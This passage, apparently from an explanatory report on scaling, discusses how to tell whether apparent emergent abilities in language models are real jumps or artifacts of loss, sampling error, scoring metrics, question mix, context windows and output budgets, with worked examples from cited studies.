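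Checkpoints from the middle of a run may behave differently from finished models, because the learning rate normally falls towards the end of training. Du and colleagues therefore trained another 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens, and let each finish its schedule. These models' scores also fell on shared curves when plotted against loss, and all of the models scored close to chance on the four harder tests. Data read from published charts of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, mostly followed a shared curve too, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss.

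Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. They also show how a threshold in loss produces one in size. For a fixed amount of training text, loss falls with the number of parameters N roughly as

L(N) = L∞ + (C/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is, and C and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. If an ability appears only when loss is below η, it appears only in models larger than

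N* = C / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

The threshold size N* therefore depends on how the developer trained the family. Suppose that α is 0.3, η is 2.2, L∞ is 1.8, and the threshold is at 10 billion parameters. If more training text lowers L∞ to 1.7, the threshold falls to about 4.8 billion. The ability still requires the same loss, but a model about half the size now reaches it. A report that an ability "appears at 10 billion parameters" is incomplete unless it also states what data the models were trained on and how much.

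Du and colleagues write that performance "gradually climbs" once loss passes the threshold, so these results don't show a jump, although Berti and colleagues describe the increase as sharp. Du and colleagues' formula requires only that scores improve as loss falls below η, so the curve can change slope at η without jumping. Plotted against model size, scores would stay flat at a low level and then rise. That rise would be hard to predict from the small models, but it need not be steep.

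The loss value of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, because losses measured with different texts or tokenizers aren't comparable. Du and colleagues suggest measuring all models on a common text and adjusting for vocabulary. Guessing gives 25 percent accuracy on four-option questions, which can hide slow early progress, so the start of improvement may be less abrupt than it looks.

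For a study of models in one family, the most useful part of this work is the comparison at equal loss. If the larger model does better at the end of training but not at equal loss, it is ahead because it learned to predict text better. If it is still ahead at equal loss, size contributes something that the loss doesn't measure.

### How many sizes, and where to put them

To support a claim that performance jumps within a doubling of model size, neighbouring sizes around the jump must be at most a factor of two apart. Two models far apart in size, like the two largest GPT-3 models, can't show how narrow the range of sizes is over which performance rises.

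It makes sense to test sizes in two passes. The first uses widely spaced sizes to find where scores begin to rise, and the second fills in that region at roughly equal ratios, such as 5, 7, 10, 14 and 20 billion parameters. On the S-curve through the two largest GPT-3 models, doubling the size each time would put about four models between 10 and 90 percent. On a curve that rises over a threefold range of sizes, doubling would put only one or two there. The comparison also needs two or three models below the rise, to show whether scores there are flat, and at least two above it, for a total of seven to nine sizes.

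Few families have that many sizes in the right range. Neighbouring Pythia models from 1B upwards are fairly well spaced, differing by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5, but OLMo 2 has a sevenfold gap between its two smallest sizes. If a missing size is too expensive to train, checkpoints of the existing models can add points to a chart plotted against loss, but not to one plotted against size.

### How many questions and samples

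If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 50 percent accuracy, 100 questions give a standard error of 5 points, so the usual 95 percent margin is about 10 points either way. Quadrupling the number of questions to 400 halves the standard error to 2.5 points, and 2,500 questions reduce it to 1 point.

Researchers need to measure scores near zero even more carefully, because they need the small models' scores to distinguish a steep curve from a sudden jump. A model that solves 1 percent of problems has a 37 percent chance of getting none right out of 100. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that a model's success rate is below 0.1 percent, a researcher needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

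Some of those attempts can repeat the same question. If a model's output is partly random, asking each question many times gives an estimate of its chance of answering it correctly. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed this kind of fine-grained measurement in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* for small models whose ordinary scores are close to zero.

Repeating questions can't replace adding new ones, however. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half of the possible questions and a 10 percent chance on the rest. With 100 questions asked once each, the standard error is 5 points. Asking each ten times lowers it only to 4.1, because most of the remaining error comes from which questions are in the test. Neither repeats nor new questions measure how much scores vary between training runs, which requires several runs with different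 random seeds. EleutherAI's PolyPythias provide nine further runs at each of five small sizes, according to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025).

### Testing a step against a curve

With enough sizes and questions, a researcher can fit two models to the same scores, a smooth S-curve and a change-point model, in which performance shifts at one particular size. A more flexible model will usually fit better, so the comparison needs a penalty for each free number. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

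BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L̂)

where k is the number of free numbers in the model, n is the number of data points, and L̂ is the probability of the observed data under the best fit. Lower is better, and a difference of more than 10 usually counts as strong evidence.

For example, the best simple step for GPT-3's three-digit addition scores jumps between 13 and 175 billion parameters. It predicts 1.6 percent correct below the jump and 80.4 percent above. The S-curve through the two largest models has a BIC about 350 lower, mainly because the step cannot fit the 13-billion model's score of 8.4 percent.

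That rules out a flat step, but the S-curve is also wrong, because it overestimates the 6.7-billion-parameter model's score by more than chance can explain. A fairer alternative would let scores rise gradually on both sides of a jump, or let the slope change at one size. These curves have more values to fit, so testing them requires more model sizes than the GPT-3 family includes, especially around the jump.

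### Varying difficulty along with size

Smooth growth in ability can look like a threshold when all the problems are equally hard. Testing every size at several levels of difficulty shows whether the supposed threshold moves. If it moves steadily as the problems get harder, reasoning ability does not appear at one particular size.

Averaging scores across easy and hard questions can also hide how performance changes with model size. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) grouped questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell, and then improved steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out, so the average stayed flat. It rose sharply once scores on easy questions began to improve again.

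*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with separate controls for three kinds of difficulty. Each puzzle describes several people by attributes such as sock colour and the last music they heard. A list of statements then changes those attributes in order, for example by making everyone in green socks listen to electronic music. After the last statement, the model must give one attribute of one person. The number of statements ranges from 20 to 250, and the share that affect the person in question ranges from 5 to 95 percent. A difficulty setting from 1 to 10 controls the number of people, attributes and conditions.

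Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on 140 combinations of three settings, with 100 puzzles per combination for most open models and 10 for the proprietary ones. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's results and calculated the load at which its accuracy falls to 50 percent, with the other two settings held at their averages.

| Model | Statements at 50 percent accuracy | Difficulty setting at 50 percent accuracy |
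|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | below 1 | below 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 36 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 164 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 383 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 9 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 112 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 153 | 12.7 |

The Qwen3 rows show that a fixed test can easily produce an apparent threshold. With a pass mark of 50 percent, only the 32-billion-parameter model passes on puzzles of 50 statements. With 20 statements the 8-billion model passes too, and with 100 statements none of the three models passes. The apparent threshold changes with puzzle length, while the underlying capacity of the two larger models differs by less than a factor of two.

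The smallest Qwen3 model seems to be almost guessing. It scored 33, 28, 19, 14 and 11 percent at the five difficulty settings, while a random choice among the possible values would score about 33, 25, 17, 13 and 9 percent. The family's scores may therefore stay near chance up to some size between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but these models can't show how abruptly the scores rise after that.

The third control, for distractors, had an unexpected effect. Most models did worst when a quarter to a half of the statements were relevant, and better when fewer or more were. At average length and difficulty, Qwen3-32B reached 50 percent accuracy only when about 94 percent of the statements were relevant, and the 8-billion-parameter model didn't reach it at any share.

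Some of the figures for the strongest models are extrapolations, since no puzzle had more than 250 statements or a difficulty above 10. A cap of about 32,000 tokens on each puzzle and answer also cut off many Gemini responses. Because Kaiser and colleagues assumed a smooth curve, their 50 percent points can be used to compare capacity between models in the same family, but not to detect a sudden collapse.

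Their results also bear on how to count parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. Its accuracy fell to 50 percent at 37 statements and a difficulty setting of 3.1, between the results for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which use all their parameters for every token. Interpolating between those two suggests that it matches a fully active model of roughly 11 to 15 billion parameters, so neither its total nor its active count would have predicted its performance correctly.

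### When the point of collapse moves irregularly

In *Logical Phase Transitions*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden failure as logic problems become more complex. The model reads a set of premises and decides whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain, so guessing scores about 33 percent. The researchers measured a problem's complexity by adding up weights for its logical operators and reasoning steps and taking the square root of the total. An "and" or "or" counts 1; a negation, a quantifier such as "all", or a reasoning step counts 2; an "if" counts 3; and an exclusive "or" counts 3.5. A problem with four "and"s, two "if"s and three steps totals 16, so its complexity is 4.

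They report that accuracy holds steady over some ranges of complexity and collapses in others, and compare this to water freezing. They sorted the problems into nine bins of increasing complexity, with these results for two of the families:

| Model | Bin 1 (percent) | Bin 5 (percent) | Bin 8 (percent) | First bin below 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0 | 44.8 | 34.3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0 | 54.3 | 36.6 | 6 |
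| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.7 | 68.9 | 51.2 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96.7 | 66.9 | 40.3 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 55.2 | 38.2 | 32.1 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.7 | 55.5 | 31.4 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.7 | 61.5 | 44.2 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93.3 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 6 |

The point of collapse doesn't move steadily with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model collapses later than the 32-billion one. Zhang and colleagues also found two separate collapses in the 4- and 12-billion Gemma models but only one in the 1- and 27-billion models. They suggest that training data and post-training may matter as much as size for the harder problems.

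Part of the irregularity may be noise. Their dataset has 1,500 test problems, or about 167 per bin if they used them all and the bins were equal, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 50 percent accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model fell just below half in bin 6, at 49.5 percent, and scored 50.8 percent in the next bin. Across all bins, Qwen2.5-14B only narrowly beat the 32-billion-parameter model, 70.2 to 68.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues also ran all the open models in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have affected some sizes more than others.

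A larger reversal in the Qwen3 family needs another explanation. In bin 5, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.0 percent and the 30-billion-parameter model scored 47.9 percent. The larger model is probably the mixture-of-experts version, which has about 3 billion active parameters. If so, the reversal comes at least partly from ordering the models by total rather than active parameters.

The collapses are less abrupt than the comparison with freezing suggests. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 6 to 17 points at each of the first five steps between bins, until it was close to guessing. A smooth curve could describe that decline well. Even a sudden collapse would be a threshold in problem difficulty for one model, not a threshold in model size for one problem.

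### A threshold beyond the data

Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, illustrate the risk of testing too few models. They tested whether models could work out a hidden string, such as a relative's name followed by a birth year, from facts scattered across several documents. When three copies of the same model worked together on the task, LLaMA-3 8B succeeded in 80 percent of trials, Mixtral in 53 percent, DeepSeek-V2 in 27 percent and LLaMA-2 13B in 20 percent. Each figure comes from only 15 trials, so the standard error is as high as 13 percentage points.

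Steele and Katz then fitted an S-curve and estimated a threshold near 50 billion active parameters. The three smaller models in the fit had 8, 12 and 13 billion (Mixtral uses about 12 of its 47 billion), and their success rates fell as size increased. The rise came entirely from one result for a 70-billion model, which they took from earlier literature. The S-curve has four free numbers and the fit had only four sizes, so a good match would be very weak evidence of a threshold. The S-curve's BIC was only 3.5 better than a power law's.

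The published numbers don't support the threshold either. Steele and Katz give its position as 24.2 on a natural-log scale, which is about 32 billion parameters rather than 50 billion. They convert the 95 percent interval, 23.1 to 25.4, to 42 to 58 billion, but it runs from about 11 to 107 billion. The fitted steepness is 0.18, which makes the curve almost flat across any existing range of model sizes. Rising from 10 to 90 percent of its height would take about a 40-billion-fold increase in size.

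Steele and Katz call the estimate highly speculative and say that testing it would require models of 30 to 70 billion parameters. Their evidence that active parameters predict reasoning is also weak. Mixtral's score falls between those of two ordinary models with similar active parameter counts, but those two scores are 60 points apart, probably because one of the models, LLaMA-3, was better trained.

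### A checklist

- Choose siblings with the same training data and recipe, and list every difference that remains.
- Plot scores against parameters without embeddings and, where possible, against loss on a common text. Give both counts for mixture-of-experts models.
- Test at least seven sizes, with neighbours no more than a factor of two apart around the suspected jump.
- Use at least 400 questions per setting, and thousands of attempts where scores are near zero.
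- Test every size at several levels of difficulty, and compare scores with the level of guessing at each.
- Fit a smooth curve and a change-point model to the same scores, with fewer free numbers than sizes.
- Place a threshold only within the range of sizes tested, and give its margin of error in parameters.

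## Can the scoring create the jump?

The scoring method can make a curve misleading even when a comparison has well-spaced siblings and thousands of questions. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many reported jumps come from strict scoring. They argue that larger siblings get each token right a little more often, and that a score that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer makes this steady improvement look like a sudden new ability.

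### When every step has to be right

Suppose an answer takes k steps and is correct only if every step is right. If the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability that the whole answer is correct is p^k.

| Chance of getting one step right | Success on 5 steps (percent) | Success on 50 steps (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 59 | 0.5 |
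| 0.95 | 77 | 8 |
| 0.98 | 90 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 95 | 61 |

On the 50-step task, a model that gets 90 percent of steps right almost never succeeds. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 4 points to the single-step score but 53 points to the whole-task score.

Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to size by assuming that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. Since the loss is −ln p, the chance of getting one token right is

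p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^(−a))

and the chance of getting all k tokens right is

p(N)^k = exp(−k × (N/c)^(−a))

where a and c are positive constants.

Under this formula, a longer answer shifts the whole curve towards larger models but leaves its shape on a logarithmic size axis unchanged. Whatever the length of the answer, going from 10 to 90 percent takes a 22^(1/a)-fold increase in size, which is 22-fold if a is 1 and about 480-fold if a is 0.5. Exact match does produce a long stretch of scores very close to zero, because the low end of this curve falls much faster than that of the S-curve used earlier.

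GPT-3's three-digit addition fits this pattern well at the larger sizes. A curve of this form through the scores at 13 and 175 billion parameters has a ≈ 0.93. It predicts 1.0 percent at 6.7 billion, where the real score was 0.9 and the S-curve predicted 3.4. At 2.7 billion, it predicts almost no correct answers out of 2,000, but the model got 15, perhaps on easy cases. The curve rises from 10 to 90 percent over a 27-fold increase in size, so exact-match scoring can explain the flat start without any sharp threshold.

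### Marking the same answers differently

For their main test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to the public in early 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They had the models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt.

When marked by exact match, scores on four- and five-digit answers stayed low and then jumped as the models got larger. The same answers improved gradually with model size when marked by token edit distance, which is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. For example, if the right answer is 3825 and each digit is one token, 3835 has an edit distance of 1, but exact match gives it no credit.

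Their account also implies that small models have a little ability, which an ordinary test has too few problems to detect. With more test problems, all four models beat chance on both tasks, even when scored by exact match. As the answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically, as p^k predicts, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion.

These results show that the small models had some ability, but ability could still jump between the two largest models, which differ 26-fold in size. A model can also improve its edit distance score without getting better at arithmetic, for example by writing a number with the right number of digits.

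Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other families with reported jumps, so they analysed the published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should appear under any sensible metric. Using the breakthroughness formula, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-labelled list of emergent tasks, more than 92 percent of the cases came from two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use each metric, since a widely used metric will account for more cases of any kind.

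A more direct test used the LaMDA models, whose outputs are public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. For a question with two options, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option.

They also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any:

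- Small networks that classify handwritten digits improved smoothly with size. When the researchers gave credit only if a network classified a whole set of up to ten digits correctly, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.
- Networks that compress and reconstruct photographs had steadily falling errors. Counting only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off produced a jump.
- Transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified handwritten characters with steadily rising accuracy. Requiring a whole sequence to be right again made the rise look sudden.

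These experiments show that a metric can create an apparent threshold, but not that it created any particular threshold seen in a language model. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that large language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Multiple choice and partial credit

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". Jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where the model only has to choose one option, so a single mistake can't spoil a long answer.

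Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice marking is all-or-nothing too. Suppose a question has two options, and four models in a family, from smallest to largest, give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The first three get no credit and the fourth gets full credit. But if the answers to different questions switch from wrong to right at different sizes, the average score rises gradually. All-or-nothing marking makes the overall score jump only if many answers switch within the same range of sizes. This could happen if small models rate the options almost equally on most questions, so that a slight improvement switches many answers at once.

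Wei and colleagues had also measured the loss on six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped. The loss on the correct answers fell even among models that scored close to chance, which seems to support hidden progress. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at a larger size, where accuracy also rose substantially. A smooth fall in loss therefore doesn't always mean a model is getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

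For tasks with written answers, Wei and colleagues tried metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap between an answer and a reference text. The jumps still appeared at the same model sizes. This is weaker evidence against a scoring effect than it looks, because in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues both metrics fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only from 5 to 10 percent.

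Some jumps remain under a continuous measure. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, cites a task involving the International Phonetic Alphabet on which the loss itself has a large kink. Wu and Lo scored answers by the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, calculated over only the listed options. Scores on a Persian question-answering task then rose smoothly, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply. Berti and colleagues add that some discontinuities persist under continuous metrics, with results from different random seeds falling into two clusters. The metric therefore explains only some reported jumps, so researchers have to check each task separately.

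### Usefulness and underlying skill

Wei also objects that exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no more useful for being close. The amount of partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary.

This is a good reason to report exact match, but it doesn't show that the underlying skill jumped. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly once that height nears a metre. The post also argues that metrics don't explain away every emergent ability, because reasoning requires getting a series of steps right, and one error can ruin everything after it.

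A jump in usefulness can therefore be real even when the underlying skill improves gradually. In the 50-step example, the model with p = 0.95 fails more than nine times out of ten, while the one with p = 0.99 succeeds more often than not. The chance of success on each step rises by only 4 percentage points, but someone who needs the whole task done gains a usable tool. To predict such a jump, a developer has to know which smaller skills the task needs and how reliable each must be. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained which metrics would show a sudden improvement or when, so the abilities were "still unpredictable".

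### How long a task siblings can carry out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use p^k to work out how long a task a model can complete. If the model must succeed with probability s, setting p^H equal to s gives a maximum length of

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50 percent success rate, H is about 7 steps at p = 0.90, 14 at 0.95, 35 at 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. When p is close to 1, H is close to 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can manage but would barely change its score on a test of single steps.

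To measure this in real models, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires almost no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. They ran 100 sequences on Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

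All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, so a one-turn test would have shown hardly any difference between them. Over many turns, the larger models in both families kept an accurate total for much longer. As with the CogniLoad puzzles, only the larger of two models in the same family could therefore pass a test of a given length. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that the gains from size were shrinking, but they declined to fit a scaling law to four or fewer sizes per family.

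Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. This implies an average accuracy of less than about 95.5 percent per turn, well below its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

The accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on, whereas p^k assumes it stays constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Larger models lost less accuracy from length, but not from errors. When Qwen3 models could reason in writing before each answer, inserted errors no longer affected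 their accuracy.

A formula based on first-turn accuracy therefore overestimates success on long tasks like this one. It can also underestimate success, because per-step accuracy p varies between problems. Suppose a model gets every step right on half the problems and 90 percent of steps right on the other half. Its average per-step accuracy is 95 percent, so the formula predicts an 8 percent success rate on 50-step problems. The real rate is about 50 percent, because the model always solves the easy half. A mixture of easy and hard problems can therefore make a jump more gradual than p^k predicts.

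### What averaging over questions hides

Suppose each question in a benchmark has its own size threshold, with every model above it answering correctly and every model below it failing. A model's score is then the share of questions whose thresholds lie below its size. The score jumps if the thresholds are bunched together, but climbs gradually if they are spread widely, even though every question has a sharp threshold.

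Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, looked for size thresholds on individual questions. They ran eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. They kept each question that every model below some size got wrong and every model from that size up got right, and labelled it with the smallest model that solved it. The method is designed so that a small set of these questions can place an unfamiliar model on the Qwen3 scale.

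The kept questions were selected because each shows a clean step, so those steps do not establish that there are many small thresholds. Gradual improvement often produces the same pattern when each model answers only once. If eight models in the family, from smallest to largest, have chances of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 90 and 95 percent of solving a question, their results will form a single clean step about 46 percent of the time. Researchers could distinguish a real threshold from gradual improvement only by asking each model the same question many times and checking whether the success rate goes from near 0 to near 100 percent between neighbouring sizes.

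Chance also matters for the questions that Hu and colleagues left out. They suggest that when a larger model fails a question that a smaller sibling solved, the cause may be contamination, meaning that a model saw the question during training. But in the invented example, 54 percent of questions would fail to form a clean step even without contamination. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B scored 44.4 percent and Qwen3-14B 39.9, a difference of nine questions on the 198-question version of the test. Contamination is possible, but sampling error is enough to explain a gap of that size.

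*STEM* also shows how the mix of questions affects how well a benchmark separates models in the same family. Hu and colleagues rate only about 20 percent of GPQA questions and 35 percent of GSM8K questions as intermediate in difficulty. The rest are too easy or too hard to distinguish models well.

Averaging can also hide opposite trends, such as those Wu and Lo found on easy and hard questions. Suppose that over five model sizes, scores on easy questions go 40, 46, 42, 60 and 80 percent, while scores on hard ones go 20, 14, 18, 30 and 60. The averages are 30, 30, 30, 45 and 70, a flat stretch followed by a rapid rise.

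Wu and Lo divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups according to how well models below the apparent threshold had done on them. One question in the hardest group is where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models assigned a probability of 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the word "doesn't", and only 0.18 to the correct one. A model that has learned the physics but doesn't account for that word will do worse on this question than random guessing. Performance on such questions can therefore fall and then rise as models get larger.

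Wu and Lo's explanation for the easy questions is less certain. They link the temporary decline to double descent, a pattern in which a network's errors on new data fall, rise and fall again as it grows. The way the questions were sorted could also explain the decline. Some may have counted as easy only because small models happened to be biased towards the right option, and performance on these would fall once larger models lost that bias.

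The opposing trends appeared on six tasks, and Wu and Lo use the trends in smaller models to forecast the later rise. But their curves combine 56 models from many families, ordered by training compute, so differences in data and training could contribute to the pattern.

### Answers in the wrong form

A model can also lose credit for a correct answer by writing it in a form the scoring program doesn't accept. If one model in the family does this more often than the others, its score will distort the trend across model sizes in a way that has little to do with reasoning.

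Sinha and colleagues found an example in their running-total task. They told the models to put only the total between two answer tags, but Qwen3-8B often put the full sum there, as in "39 + 51 = 90". They counted this as an error because they had forbidden written working. Malformed answers made up only about a tenth of the results for most models, so they don't explain the overall trend. But they lowered Qwen3-8B's score more than those of the other Qwen3 models. In a test with fewer model sizes, that could make the improvement from Qwen3-8B to the next size up look larger than it was.

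In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect when they gave the same puzzles in two formats. In their puzzle set, Spatial-Gym, a model must draw a path across a grid. The path must not cross itself and must satisfy rules, such as passing through certain dots or separating stones of different colours. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 500 puzzles.

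When the models had to write the whole path at once, the score rose to 12.6 percent at 14 billion parameters and then dropped to 5.2 percent at 32 billion, below the 4-billion-parameter model's score. The drop amounts to 37 puzzles, too many to be explained by which puzzles happened to be chosen. In the other format, the model chose one move at a time from a list of legal moves, so it couldn't write an invalid path. Accuracy in this format rose steadily with size, from 2.6 percent for the smallest model to 10.6 percent for the largest.

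Kaesberg and colleagues think formatting errors probably caused the 32-billion-parameter model's poor result. The steady rise in the second format supports this, but the two formats differ in more than the chance of an invalid path. Choosing one move at a time may make it harder to plan ahead. The 14-billion-parameter model did worse in that format than when it wrote the whole path, and so did GPT-OSS 120B, which fell from 21.6 to 16.0 percent. Counting the invalid paths at each size would show how much of the 32-billion-parameter model's drop came from formatting.

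## Can context length or a cap on output explain the gap?

Scoring programs usually mark an unfinished answer as wrong. A model can also fail because a problem is too long to fit in its context window. If either happens more often at one model size than at another, the scores will show a gap that looks like a threshold in reasoning ability.

### Four kinds of length

The context window is the figure that developers advertise. The prompt, the model's written reasoning and its answer all have to fit inside it.

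The training length is the longest text the developer used in training. It can be shorter than the advertised window, because developers can extend the window afterwards by changing how the model represents word positions. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) lists a native window of about 262,000 tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, extendable to about a million.

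A model's effective length is the longest text on which it still does a given task well. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Scores over the whole range were on average 24 percent lower than scores on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5 percent for one version of GLM-4.7. The drop also depended on the task. GPT-5.2's score for finding information in the text fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning from examples in the prompt was still 98.

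The output budget is the most tokens a model may generate in a test, including its reasoning. The tester chooses it, so it can differ between studies of the same model.

In some families, the larger models have longer context windows. The figures in the table come from the developers' reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 3, from Google's Gemma 4 model card as quoted in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026), and from Al-Negheimish and colleagues for Qwen3.5. K stands for 1,024 tokens.

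| Family | Window of smaller models | Window of larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32K (0.6B, 1.7B) | 128K (8B, 14B, 32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 32K (1B) | 128K (4B, 12B, 27B) |
| Gemma 4 | 128K (E2B, E4B) | 256K (31B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 256K (4B) | 256K (27B) |

The GPT-3 models all had the same window, so a difference in windows can't explain their jumps in arithmetic.

### When the problem does not fit

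If a tester gives the Qwen3 models a 40,000-token logic problem, the 0.6B and 1.7B models fail however well they reason, because the problem doesn't fit in their context windows. The models from 8B upwards can fit it, so they might solve it. Scores therefore jump more sharply than any S-curve, at a size that depends only on where Alibaba changed the context window. More questions or partial credit wouldn't reveal that context length caused the jump, because the small models fail every question of that length.

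Many testing programs shorten a text that is too long for a model's context window instead of rejecting it. Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of such texts and scored the answers as usual, reasoning that the score then reflects what the model can do within its limits. That score is useful to someone choosing a model, but it combines the effects of the window's size and how well the model uses it. Some of the decline they measured at 1 million tokens may come from models that received only part of the text.

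Cutting the text lowers scores more on problems that need several facts. A model with a 32K window can process only a quarter of a 128K text, so a single fact placed at random survives the cut 25 percent of the time. Two facts placed independently both survive about 6 percent of the time, and three survive less than 2 percent. A larger sibling with a 128K window would receive all of them, so a chart of the scores would suggest that only the larger model can combine facts.

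Even when the text fits, a test may fill one model's window and only half of another's. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on a test of finding the right passage among similar ones in a text of about 128,000 tokens. That is roughly the whole window of E2B and E4B, which have 2.3 and 4.5 billion effective parameters, but half the window of the 31B model. E2B scored 19.1, E4B 25.4, the 12B model 43.4 and the 31B model 66.4. The older Gemma 3 27B scored only 13.5, although it has the same window as E2B and more than ten times the effective parameters. So neither window length nor model size reliably predicts how much text a model can use effectively.

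Problem length doesn't explain Gemma 4's gap on the 2026 AIME competition, where E4B scored 42.5 percent and the 12B model 77.5 percent. AIME problems are only a few sentences long and easily fit in both models' context windows. A cap on output could still contribute to a gap like this, because the reasoning can be a hundred times longer than the problem.

### When the model runs out of tokens

A tester who gives every model the same output budget may still treat them unequally, because models differ in how much they write. Imagine two siblings that would each solve 80 percent of a set of problems if they could always finish. The smaller one typically needs 12,000 tokens and the larger one 6,000. For each model, about two-thirds of answers are within a factor of 1.8 of its typical length, and answer length has nothing to do with whether the answer is right. Assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic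 scale of length, these are the scores if unfinished answers count as wrong:

| Output budget (tokens) | Smaller model (percent) | Larger model (percent) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 21 | 56 | 35 |
| 16,384 | 56 | 76 | 20 |
| 32,768 | 76 | 80 | 4 |
| 65,536 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

With a pass mark of 50 percent and the smallest budget, only the larger model passes, although both reason equally well. In practice, harder problems usually take longer to solve, so a tight budget lowers scores mostly on hard problems and does not change scores on easy ones. The apparent threshold therefore appears on hard problems, where a researcher would expect a real one.

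The Qwen3.5 models show that running out of tokens can matter even on short problems. Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave them 82,000 tokens of output per problem, but the models still failed mainly by not reaching an answer. This happened even on problems with a median input of only about 2,500 tokens. The context window was not the cause, because the longest problems had a median input of about 62,000 tokens, and adding the full output budget brings that to 144,000, well within the native window.

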